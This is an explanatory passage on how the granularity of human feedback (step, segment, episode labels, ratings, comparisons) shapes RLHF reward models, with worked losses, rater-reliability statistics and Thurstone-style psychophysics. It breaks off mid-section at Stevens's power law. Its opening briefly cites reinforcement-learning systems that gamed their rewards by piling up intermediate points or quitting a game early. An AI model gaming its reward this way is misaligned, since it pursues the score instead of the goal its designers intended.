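# How the granularity of human feedback affects the reliability of learned rewards

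## What kinds of human feedback are there, and how does each become a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of what the systems do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Somebody has to write the rule that produces the reward. That is easy for chess, because the rules of the game define a win. Nobody knows how to write one for a robot that helps around the house or a chatbot that explains a lease, and a rule that is nearly right can go badly wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions systems that piled up intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

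RLHF replaces the written rule with a learned one. People judge a sample of outputs, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The reward model can then score far more outputs than people could read, and the main system trains against its scores. Having people give the rewards directly is usually impractical because, as Kaufmann and colleagues explain, it takes too much effort, training stalls while the system waits for an answer, and people struggle to score single actions consistently. People can also be asked to demonstrate good behaviour, but they may not be able to produce it. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert observes that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they can write it.

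### Span, response and criteria

Granularity is how finely feedback divides what people judge. The word tends to run together three choices that a designer can make separately.

Feedback varies in its span, which is how much behaviour each judgment covers. A person can judge a single step (one line of a solution, one move of a robot arm), a segment of several steps, or a whole episode. Long spans give the judge context but make it hard to work out which part of the behaviour led to the score, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Short spans mostly remove that problem, but Kaufmann and colleagues note that they are often tedious to label. Segments are a compromise. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) give the example of a drive that annotators judge in pieces, such as crossing a junction or parking.

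Feedback also differs in the form of the response, which can be yes or no, one of several categories, a number, or a comparison with something else. A rater who gives a number to a single item must supply a reference point and hold it steady, whereas in a comparison the other item is the reference point. Comparisons also vary in how fine their scales are. According to Lambert, an early interface for Anthropic's Claude models had eight points and no tie, so raters had to favor one item, while the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena allowed ties.

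The last choice is how many criteria to rate. A rater can give one overall verdict or separate verdicts on criteria such as correctness and clarity. These three choices can be combined in any way. For example, a rater can give a thumbs-up to one line of algebra or to an hour-long conversation, and can use a five-point scale for one criterion or for five.

### One solution, judged seven ways

In one school problem, a train covers 180 km and would have taken an hour less if it had gone 15 km/h faster. The task is to find its speed, which is 45 km/h. A language model writes solution A, which has 14 steps. Steps 1 to 8 set up the equation and correctly reduce it to v² + 15v − 2700 = 0. Step 9 applies the quadratic formula with +15 instead of −15. Steps 10 to 14 follow correctly from that error and arrive at 60 km/h. Solution B reaches 45 km/h but skips most of the explanation.

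| Feedback | Label for solution A | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome label | Wrong | Where the mistake is, and that eight steps before it are sound |
| Step labels | Steps 1–8 correct, step 9 incorrect | Everything after step 9, and how well the solution explains itself |
| Segment labels | Thumbs up for steps 1–7, thumbs down for 8–14 | Which of the last seven steps failed |
| Episode rating | 2 out of 5 | Where and why the solution lost points |
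| Ratings on five criteria | Helpfulness 2, correctness 1, coherence 4, complexity 2, verbosity 3 | Where the mistake is, and how much each criterion should count |
| Pairwise comparison | B is better | Whether B is any good, and by how much it wins |
| Comparison with strength | B is better, but not "much better" | Whether B is any good, and the reason for the choice |

The step labels stop at step 9 because they follow the rule in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), where people labelled a model's mathematical solutions only up to the first mistake. They marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. Under this rule, step labels carry the same information as an outcome label when a solution is correct, and also show where the first mistake is when it is incorrect. The researchers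 collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, or roughly eleven per solution.

The great advantage of an outcome label is that a program can often produce it by checking the final answer. But the label can miss mistakes in the reasoning. If solution A had contained another mistake that happened to bring its answer back to 45 km/h, the program would have marked it correct.

People can also rewrite step 9 or write out a model solution instead of giving a verdict. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define six types of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of features, and preferences between features. Several of these can be turned into comparisons. They pair each correction with the original and each demonstration with random behaviour, and treat the correction or demonstration as the better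 of the two. They simulated all their feedback, so their work shows how to use these types of feedback, but not how well people give them.

### Four training objectives

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the label. The kind of label determines the kind of loss.

For ratings the usual choice is squared error. Write $x$ for the problem, $y$ for the solution, $v$ for the rating and $r_\theta(x,y)$ for the reward model's score, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters:

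$$L = \big(r_\theta(x,y) - v\big)^2$$

If the rater gave solution A a 2 and the model predicts 3.5, the loss is the squared error, 2.25. With five criteria, the model predicts five scores, each with its own error. This objective treats the distance from 1 to 2 as equal to the distance from 4 to 5, and one rater's 2 as equivalent to another's.

Comparisons need no ruler. The standard objective comes from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, a close relative of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's earlier model. It gives each item a score and makes the chance of preferring one item a logistic function of the difference:

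$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If the reward model scores B at 1 and A at 0, it predicts that people will choose B about 73% of the time. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, so it is 0.31 if the rater chose B and 1.31 if the rater chose A. Where raters can declare a tie, researchers commonly count it as half a win for each side. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A reward model that learns from comparisons alone therefore has no fixed zero and no score that means "good enough".

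When raters also say how strongly they prefer one response, most developers keep only which response won. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of using the strength as well. One subtracts it from the score difference in the loss formula, so that a "much better" pair needs a wider gap. The other multiplies the loss by it, so that a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 test pairs with known better answers, accuracy was 91.5% with or without subtraction, and multiplying raised it to 92.7%.

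The same study is unusual in having annotators rate both responses from 1 to 5 and then compare them. A squared-error model of the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, so neither objective had a clear advantage. The labels did differ, because among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the pooled comparison still favoured one response 45.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons pick up finer distinctions. That is plausible, but the figure probably overstates how often they do. Annotators could not choose a tie, and three people choosing a side at random would all agree a quarter of the time. Chance agreement was even more likely here because the study pooled only the three most similar of up to five answers.

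Step labels call for cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the labeller marked step $i$ correct and 0 if not, and let $p_i$ be the model's probability that the step is correct:

$$L = -\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

For solution A, the sum covers steps 1 to 9. If the model gives step 9, which is wrong, a 90% chance of being correct, the loss for that step is 2.30, compared with 0.02 for a correct step rated at 98%. To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities. A solution with fourteen steps at 98% scores 0.75. If step 9 is rated at 10% instead, the score falls to 0.08.

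The same loss can be used with an outcome label. In the version that Lambert describes, the single label applies at every token (a word or piece of a word) in the solution, so all of solution A, including its eight good steps, gets the target "incorrect". To learn that those steps are harmless, the reward model needs other solutions in which similar steps lead to the right answer.

The remaining objective tries to recover step rewards from a score for something longer. It assumes that the score $R$ of a segment or an episode is the sum of the rewards of its steps, and it fits that sum by squared error:

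$$L = \Big(R - \sum_{t=1}^{14} r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation before step $t$ and $a_t$ is the step itself. Suppose the score is solution A's rating of 2. A reward of one seventh for each of the fourteen steps fits this score perfectly, but so does a reward of 2 for step 9, the only wrong step, and zero for the rest. One score is therefore not enough to determine the fourteen rewards. Scores from many episodes can determine them if the same steps appear in different combinations, and *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) treats the task as a least-squares regression on how often each step occurs. In written text, almost no step recurs word for word, so the reward model must generalise from similar steps.

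Other losses can also use the sum of step rewards. Du and colleagues model the probability of a thumbs-up on a segment as a logistic function of the segment's total reward. When people compare two clips of robot behaviour, each clip's score in the Bradley-Terry formula is normally the sum of its step rewards.

*Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) used 1,656 recorded video conversations, about half an hour long on average, after which participants rated how positive they had felt. The reward model had to give each turn a reward so that the rewards added up to that rating. The best version had a squared error of 172, against 245 for always guessing the average rating, so the sums did track the ratings. That doesn't show whether the individual rewards went to the right turns. Turns at which the listener looked pleased earned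 only 0.007 more than the rest. Adding a second loss term for the listener's expression widened that gap to 0.063, as expected, and left the fit to the ratings almost unchanged at 177. A smile is weak evidence that a remark was good, and the researchers trained each model only once. Still, two quite different divisions of the reward fitted the overall ratings about equally well.

*Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) calls the sum a common structural assumption, and its plausibility depends on the task. In a conversation, one dull remark may well lower the total only slightly. In solution A, adding rewards can let thirteen acceptable steps outweigh the wrong one, whereas multiplying probabilities lets a single bad step give the whole solution a low score.

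### Who gives the labels now

Paid workers still compare outputs. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks, and also mentions the use of synthetic data from other models. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers depend heavily on human pairwise comparisons but disclose little about the process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes human feedback as central to post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Wan-Image* (2026) describes training aesthetic experts to annotate images. Models also compare outputs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used a large language model instead of human annotators to make its experiments cheaper to scale and repeat.

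Step labels now rely much less on people, mainly because human labeling is expensive. A popular substitute, which *Athena* (2025) describes, is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. If it succeeds in six of eight attempts from step 8 of solution A but only one of eight from step 9, step 9 appears to contain the mistake. Other teams ask a model to label the step directly. In *StepSafe* (2026), which concerns the safety of an AI agent's actions, GPT-5.6 proposes each label and a separate model accepts, revises or rejects it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points to recent work that gets step labels from formal verification tools, which check reasoning mechanically.

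People often still check labels that were produced automatically. *PRO-Step* (2026) labelled 50 episodes by hand and agreed with the model's step labels 84% of the time. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) had researchers inspect 450 step labels that came from sampled completions, and they corrected 46, about 10%. They were reviewing existing labels, which makes it easier to let a doubtful one stand. A model can also choose the criteria. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a small model wrote the scoring criteria for creative writing. On the three writing models compared, revisions that followed its criteria scored as high as or higher than revisions that followed human-curated ones.

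## How is the reliability of human labels measured?

Suppose a second person rates solution A 3 out of 5, where the first gave it 2. One of them may have misread step 9. They may agree about the solution, but the second person marks more generously. Or they may value different things, with the first penalizing the wrong answer and the second giving credit for the eight correct steps before the mistake. We can't tell these cases apart from two ratings alone, so researchers collect many labels and fit a model of how people produce them.

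### A simple model of a rater

A useful starting point treats a label as a straight-line function of quality, plus noise:

$$y_{ij} = a_i + b_i q_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the label that rater $i$ gives item $j$, and $q_j$ is the item's true quality. The offset $a_i$ is how generous the rater is overall, the sensitivity $b_i$ is how strongly the rater's labels respond to quality, and $e_{ij}$ is random error, such as a misreading or a misclick. For yes-or-no labels, a logistic function converts the same sum into a probability.

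Offset and sensitivity together make up a rater's scale use. Take three solutions whose true quality is −1, 0 and 1. A rater with an offset of 3 and a sensitivity of 1 scores them 2, 3 and 4. A rater with an offset of 4 and a sensitivity of 0.5 scores them 3.5, 4 and 4.5. The two raters disagree on every score, although neither has made a mistake. *PEBS* (2026) describes this pattern among RLHF raters who score on a 0–100 scale. Some compress the scale, some stretch it and some start from a different baseline, so a reward model trained on the pooled scores fits an average rater who matches no actual person.

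A common correction is to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the rater's standard deviation, a measure of spread. *Neural networks for Text-to-Speech evaluation* (2026) does this with ratings of synthetic speech. In the example above, both raters end up with −1.22, 0 and 1.22. But if one rater received better solutions than the others, subtracting the average removes a real difference in quality. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies a rater's noise along with the signal, so it doesn't make the ratings of someone who barely notices quality more reliable.

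Measurement theory defines reliability as the share of the variation in labels that comes from true differences between items. For a single rater in this model, that is

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{b_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)}{b_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If quality and noise both have a variance of 1, a rater with a sensitivity of 1 has a reliability of 0.5, and a rater with a sensitivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.2. Standardising changes neither figure.

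Averaging over many raters tends to cancel out random error but not shared bias, which pushes them all in the same direction. To represent shared bias, the model needs another term, $c_i s_j$, where $s_j$ is some feature of the item other than quality, such as its length, and $c_i$ is how far that feature sways rater $i$. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) fits a model of this form to 45 million ratings from Community Notes, a program on the social network X in which users write notes on misleading posts and others rate how helpful the notes are. In this model, $s_j$ is a note's political slant. Splitting the data in half showed that sensitivity to quality was a stable trait of individual raters. Giving more weight to raters who were more sensitive to quality matched the existing algorithm's accuracy on high-traffic notes with 26–40%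 fewer ratings.

The method can separate the effect of raters' politics from the quality of a note because the raters have different political leanings. If every rater favoured long notes to the same degree, no one could tell from the ratings alone how much of a note's score came from its length.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) attribute labelling errors to the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies and momentary lapses. They tested this on 500 items for which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. Departures from the consensus label depended mostly on the item, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale, against 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for rounds of labelling. On that task at least, rewriting or dropping the confusing items would have helped more than replacing a weak annotator.

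### Measuring agreement

Nobody can observe true quality directly, so researchers usually estimate reliability from how well labels agree. Raw agreement is the share of items to which two people give the same label. It is easy to understand but can look good by accident, because two people who both say "correct" nearly every time will usually match even if neither reads the solutions. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

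$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if both people assigned labels at random, each at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two people label 100 steps from mathematical solutions, and each marks 90 of them correct:

| | Rater 2: correct | Rater 2: incorrect |
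|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: correct | 85 | 5 |
| Rater 1: incorrect | 5 | 5 |

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 steps, each marks 90 of them "correct", and they agree on 90 steps. By chance, they would both say "correct" 81% of the time and both say "incorrect" 1% of the time, so the expected chance agreement $P_e$ is 0.82 and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. If each had marked half the steps "correct", the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

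The low kappa reflects a real weakness. At least one rater marked 15 of the steps incorrect, and they agreed on only five of those. If the labels are meant to find mistakes, that disagreement matters more than the 85 steps both raters marked correct. But kappa can also be very low when little is wrong. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), pairs of annotators checked the output of an automated system that was nearly always right, and kappa fell to 0.000 on subsets where one annotator gave every item the same label. The formula guarantees this, because chance agreement then equals observed agreement, whatever labels the other annotator gives.

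Statisticians disagree about whether this is a flaw, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) recounts. Kilem Gwet objects that kappa's chance term treats every label as a guess, while Kraemer and colleagues reply that no measure easily reaches high reliability when the items are nearly all alike. Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and is 0.88 for the 100 steps. The practical solution is to publish raw agreement next to the corrected figure, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does, and preferably the table of counts too.

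Kappa works for two raters and treats all disagreements as equally bad. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. As James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains, it can handle any number of raters, missing labels and several kinds of scale. It compares disagreement within items to the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Two categorical labels have a distance of 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For numerical ratings, the distance is usually the squared difference. If one rater gives four solutions 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the squared difference on each solution is 1. The average squared difference between two of the eight ratings picked at random is 3.43, so alpha is 1 − 1/3.43, or 0.71.

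Intra-rater agreement applies the same coefficients to one person who labels the same items twice. It isolates random error, since a person's offset and tastes presumably change little between the two occasions, though someone who remembers their earlier answers will look more consistent than they are. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), 16 people rated 800 machine translations from 1 to 5 and saw 200 of them twice. Alpha between people was 0.23 and rose to 0.28 after standardising, so differences in how people used the scale explained some of the disagreement. The average person's alpha with themselves was 0.40. Most of the unreliability therefore came from people's inconsistency with themselves, and differences between people added to it.

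Split-half reliability can be measured without asking raters to label the same item twice. Researchers divide the raters at random into two groups, average each group's labels for every item, and correlate the two sets of averages. They can also split one person's record in half, as Goyal and colleagues did to check that sensitivity was a lasting trait.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

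Agreement is mainly interesting as a clue to accuracy. Imagine a set of comparisons that each have a right answer, and two raters who work independently and are each right with probability $p$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

If two people agree on 73% of the comparisons, each is right about 84% of the time. Agreement is lower than accuracy because the two disagree whenever just one of them makes a mistake.

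*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) models chatbot users who pick the better of two answers, and gives each user an attentiveness $\eta$ between 0, for someone who flips a coin, and 1, for someone who always chooses carefully. When one answer is clearly better, the model implies that a user's accuracy is $(1+\eta)/2$ and that two equally attentive users agree with probability $(1+\eta^2)/2$. Agreement of 73% then implies an attentiveness of 0.68, as if each user judged carefully about two-thirds of the time and guessed on the rest.

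The 84% figure is a best case, because it holds only if all comparisons are equally hard. Suppose both raters know the answer to 46% of the comparisons and guess on the rest. Half of their guesses match, so they still agree 73% of the time, but each is right only 73% of the time. Any other mixture of easy and hard comparisons that produces 73% agreement gives an accuracy between 73% and 84%, as long as the raters err independently and never do worse than guessing.

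Shared bias can make accuracy even lower. If both raters wrongly prefer a longer answer on 15% of comparisons, those errors count as agreement. If overall agreement is 73% and the other 85% of comparisons are equally difficult, each rater is right on only about 68% of all comparisons.

Raters can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. If the public splits 84 to 16 on every comparison, two careful people chosen at random will agree 73% of the time. The formula is the same, but $p$ is now the size of the majority. Agreement alone therefore can't distinguish fairly accurate raters on factual questions from perfectly careful raters on matters of taste.

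### Averaging several raters

Random error shrinks when several people label the same item. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ raters from the reliability $r$ of one:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

The gain from averaging raters follows from the definition of reliability. If a single rater's reliability is 0.28, then 28 parts in 100 of the variation are signal and 72 are noise. Averaging five independent raters leaves the signal unchanged and cuts the noise to 72/5, or 14.4 parts, so the reliability of the average is 28/42.4, or 0.66. Each additional rater helps less. Ten raters would reach 0.80, and it would take 24 to reach 0.90.

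Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula against real labels. They had crowd workers rate the similarity of 353 word pairs in two rounds, with 13 ratings per pair in each round. Single ratings from the two rounds had an alpha of 0.574, and averages of 13 ratings had an alpha of 0.940, compared with the 0.946 that the formula predicts. They recommend publishing both kinds of figure, since the single-rater figure describes the labelling process and the figure for averages describes the data that people use.

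A majority vote serves a similar purpose for yes-or-no labels. If three independent raters are each right 84% of the time, their majority vote is right about 93% of the time.

Both calculations assume that raters' errors are independent. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), which applies Spearman-Brown to a panel of AI judges, treats the result as an upper bound because the formula assumes that the judges are interchangeable. Averaging also does not remove a bias that all raters share, so adding raters only gives a more precise estimate of quality plus that bias.

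### Comparing coefficients from different formats

It is tempting to line up an alpha for ratings, a kappa for step labels and a raw percentage for comparisons, and to conclude that the highest number belongs to the most reliable format. The eight ratings from the alpha example, in which one person always marks a point higher than the other, show why this fails:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0% |
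| Alpha, treating ratings as categories | −0.12 |
| Alpha, using squared differences | 0.71 |
| Alpha, using squared differences, after standardising | 1.00 |
| Correlation | 1.00 |

Every row uses the same judgments from the same people, and only which differences count as disagreement changes. Kreutzer and colleagues also collected comparisons. They computed alpha with an interval scale for the ratings and an ordinal scale for the comparisons, so even coefficients from a single experiment should be compared with care.

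Measured reliability depends as much on the choice of items as on the choice of coefficient. If the raters' noise has a variance of 1 and the quality of the solutions has a variance of 4, reliability is 0.8. If the same raters label a more uniform batch, with a quality variance of 1, it falls to 0.5. Comparisons have the same problem, because raters agree more often on pairs that differ widely than on close ones. This is one reason to distrust the verbal grades that often accompany kappa, such as "moderate" or "substantial". James also notes that the cut-offs for these grades are not universally accepted.

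A fair test of whether ratings or direct comparisons are more reliable has to use the same items and produce the same kind of label. For example, researchers can treat the solution a person rated higher in each pair as that person's choice, then measure whether people agree more on these choices or on direct comparisons of the same pairs.

### Reliability is not validity

A high agreement coefficient means that people would probably give much the same labels again, even if those labels don't measure the right thing. If annotators were instructed to prefer the longer solution, they would agree almost perfectly, but their labels would be useless for training a model to do algebra.

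Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF has a more basic validity problem because some labels may not express a preference at all. They draw on two ideas from the behavioural sciences, non-attitudes and constructed preferences. A non-attitude is an answer given by someone who has no opinion, perhaps to be cooperative. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so a change of wording can change the answer.

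Ghafouri and colleagues propose detecting such labels by showing people the same item twice, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, and checking whether each person's answers to related items are consistent. They applied some of these tests to two existing datasets. One, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbot replies. The other comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

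Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical replies from the same model to the same prompt. One person's three scores for a standard greeting were 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled view. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

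PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the reliability check used pairs with similar wording. On three pairs that a single researcher judged equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, some annotators may have seen a difference that the researcher didn't, since the average ratings of the two reactor prompts were 15 points apart.

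Their best-known reported result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, based on simulated votes by groups of five. They measured each annotator's consistency by comparing how much the person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or child harm, with how much they varied within random sets. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. But in their appendix, only 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) flip when just the more consistent half votes, and 11 flip when just the less consistent half votes. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two groups.

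Even 11% would be a lot, but this measure of inconsistency is questionable. PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and severe prompts, so a careful annotator may have good reason to rate prompts on the same theme very differently. An annotator who judged by topic alone, marking every prompt about children as harmful, would count as more consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

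Their critics can also reply that much disagreement is stable and real. Li and colleagues found that people who had seen more abuse online tended to rate prompts as more harmful. Personal traits and their interactions explained only about 7% of the variation in ratings, but pure noise would not correlate with people's traits. Chew and colleagues have more direct evidence, because their four annotators returned after two months to review the earlier labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times as high for ambiguous items, although this figure is inflated because the researchers had identified ambiguity partly from the labels themselves. Yet annotators were more likely to stand by their own earlier labels on ambiguous items, where the odds of rejecting them were about a third lower.

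Repeating items is the cheapest way to tell the two situations apart. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5–8% of their items again, at least 20 items later, and estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. When there are no repeats, *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) proposes looking for votes that are unusual for the person who cast them, because these are more likely to be errors than real disagreement. Neither check shows what a consistent person means by a label. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean comforting. Both would pass a repeat test, so researchers would have to ask them how they understood the word to find the difference.

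## What does psychophysics show about numbers as reports of judgment?

Psychophysics is the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. Its founders in nineteenth-century Germany asked people to judge weights, lights and sounds. Unlike people who train reward models, they could check these judgments against physical measurements, for example by weighing an object on a balance. Much of what psychologists know about how people turn an impression into a number comes from this work.

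### Just noticeable differences

Someone who lifts weights of 100 and 101 grams will often pick the wrong one as heavier, and may change their answer on the next try. Because there is no sharp threshold, psychologists define the just noticeable difference as the difference a person judges correctly at a chosen rate, usually 75%, which is halfway between guessing and certainty.

Ernst Weber found in the 1830s that this difference grows with the stimulus. If a person needs 103 grams to tell a weight from 100 grams, they will need about 206 to tell one from 200, and 1,030 to tell one from a kilogram. Weber's law is that the ratio stays constant:

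$$\frac{\Delta R}{R} = k$$

Here $R$ is the physical magnitude and $\Delta R$ is the just noticeable difference. The law holds fairly well over a middle range but breaks down for very faint stimuli.

Gustav Fechner went further and treated every just noticeable difference as an equal step in sensation. If each step is a 3% increase in weight, it takes about 23 steps to get from 100 to 200 grams and another 23 to get from 200 to 400. Each doubling then adds the same amount of felt heaviness, so sensation $S$ grows with the logarithm of the stimulus $R$, which Fechner wrote as $S = K \log R$, where $K$ is a constant.

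Fechner's law doesn't follow from Weber's. In *Three Psychophysical Laws* (1927), Thurstone pointed out that Weber's law is about how often people confuse two stimuli, while Fechner's is about how strong each one seems. Two differences that people notice equally often need not seem equally large. An engineer who reads the win rate between two chatbot answers as a margin of quality makes the same leap from frequency to size.

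### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone derived a unit of measurement from the inconsistency of people's judgments. He assumed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, and that these impressions are normally distributed along a scale. The mean, $\mu$, is the item's scale value, and the standard deviation, $\sigma$, measures how ambiguous the item is. A person who compares A with B has one impression of each and picks the item whose impression falls higher on the scale.

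The difference between two normal variables is also normal. Its mean is $\mu_B - \mu_A$ and its variance is $\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\sigma_A\sigma_B$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two impressions. The person prefers B whenever the difference is above zero, so

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_B - \mu_A}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right)$$

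where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

Each pair of items supplies only one observed proportion, which is too little to pin down so many unknowns. Thurstone therefore described five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. Case V, the simplest, gives every item the same $\sigma$ and sets $r$ to zero. The denominator becomes $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and solving for the distance gives

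$$\mu_B - \mu_A = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(P)$$

Suppose 76 of 100 raters prefer B to A. The point on the bell curve with 76% of the area below it is 0.706. Multiplying that by 1.414 gives 1.00, so B is one standard deviation better than A. *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011) uses the standard deviation of the difference as its unit, so the same preference is 0.71 on its scale.

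Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling", and its assumptions can fail in ways that matter for AI feedback. Some items are more ambiguous than others. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, he illustrated this with three specimens, each 1.5 times as ambiguous as the one before. B beats A and C beats B equally often, 71% of the time, yet the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B. The correlation between a rater's impressions of two items may also not be zero. A rater in a generous mood sees more merit in both items, which makes $r$ positive, while a contrast between the items pushes the impressions apart and makes $r$ negative.

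The original theory also concerned one observer who judges the same pair many times. Raters are not asked to repeat a comparison that often, so preference data usually pool single votes from many people, as Thurstone did in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*. The spread in judgments then includes differences in taste. Thurstone thought pooling was safe unless prejudices split the group. Chatbot users are split in this way if half want short answers and half want thorough ones. Case V would then put both kinds of answer at the same point on the scale, although every user has a strong preference.

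### How close Thurstone is to Bradley-Terry

The Bradley-Terry model differs from Case V only in the shape of the noise. As Tsukida and Gupta explain, it amounts to giving each impression a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve, instead of a normal one. The difference between two impressions then follows a logistic curve. This table sets the two models to agree at 76% and shows what each predicts at other distances:

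| Distance, in standard deviations | Thurstone Case V | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 64.0% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 97.0% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 99.0% |

The third row also shows how each model combines comparisons. If C beats B 76% of the time and B beats A 76% of the time, Case V adds the two distances and predicts that C will beat A 92% of the time. Bradley-Terry multiplies the odds, which are 3.17 to 1 for each comparison, and predicts about 10 to 1, or 91%. It would take thousands of votes on one pair to tell these predictions apart. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the fitted models are usually very similar, and researchers often choose between them for convenience. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) uses Bradley-Terry partly because the logistic function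 is easier to compute.

Both models measure distance poorly when the vote is lopsided. With 100 raters, a change from 55 votes to 57 moves the Case V distance by 0.07 standard deviations, while a change from 97 to 99 moves it by 0.63. A unanimous vote puts the two items infinitely far apart. One common fix is to give the losing item half a vote. Tsukida and Gupta prefer to fit all the pairs together, so that an item's results against other items keep its score finite.

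### Magnitude estimation and the power law

In the 1950s, the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people directly for numbers, using a method called magnitude estimation. A person hears a sound and gives it any positive number that seems right. If the next sound seems twice as loud, the person gives it twice the number, and if it seems a third as loud, a third of the number. The experimenter averages several people's numbers for each sound and plots the logarithm of the average against the logarithm of the sound's physical intensity.

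For many senses the points fall close to a straight line. A straight line on those axes is a power law:

$$\psi = k\,\varphi^{a}, \qquad \log\psi = \log k + a\log\varphi$$

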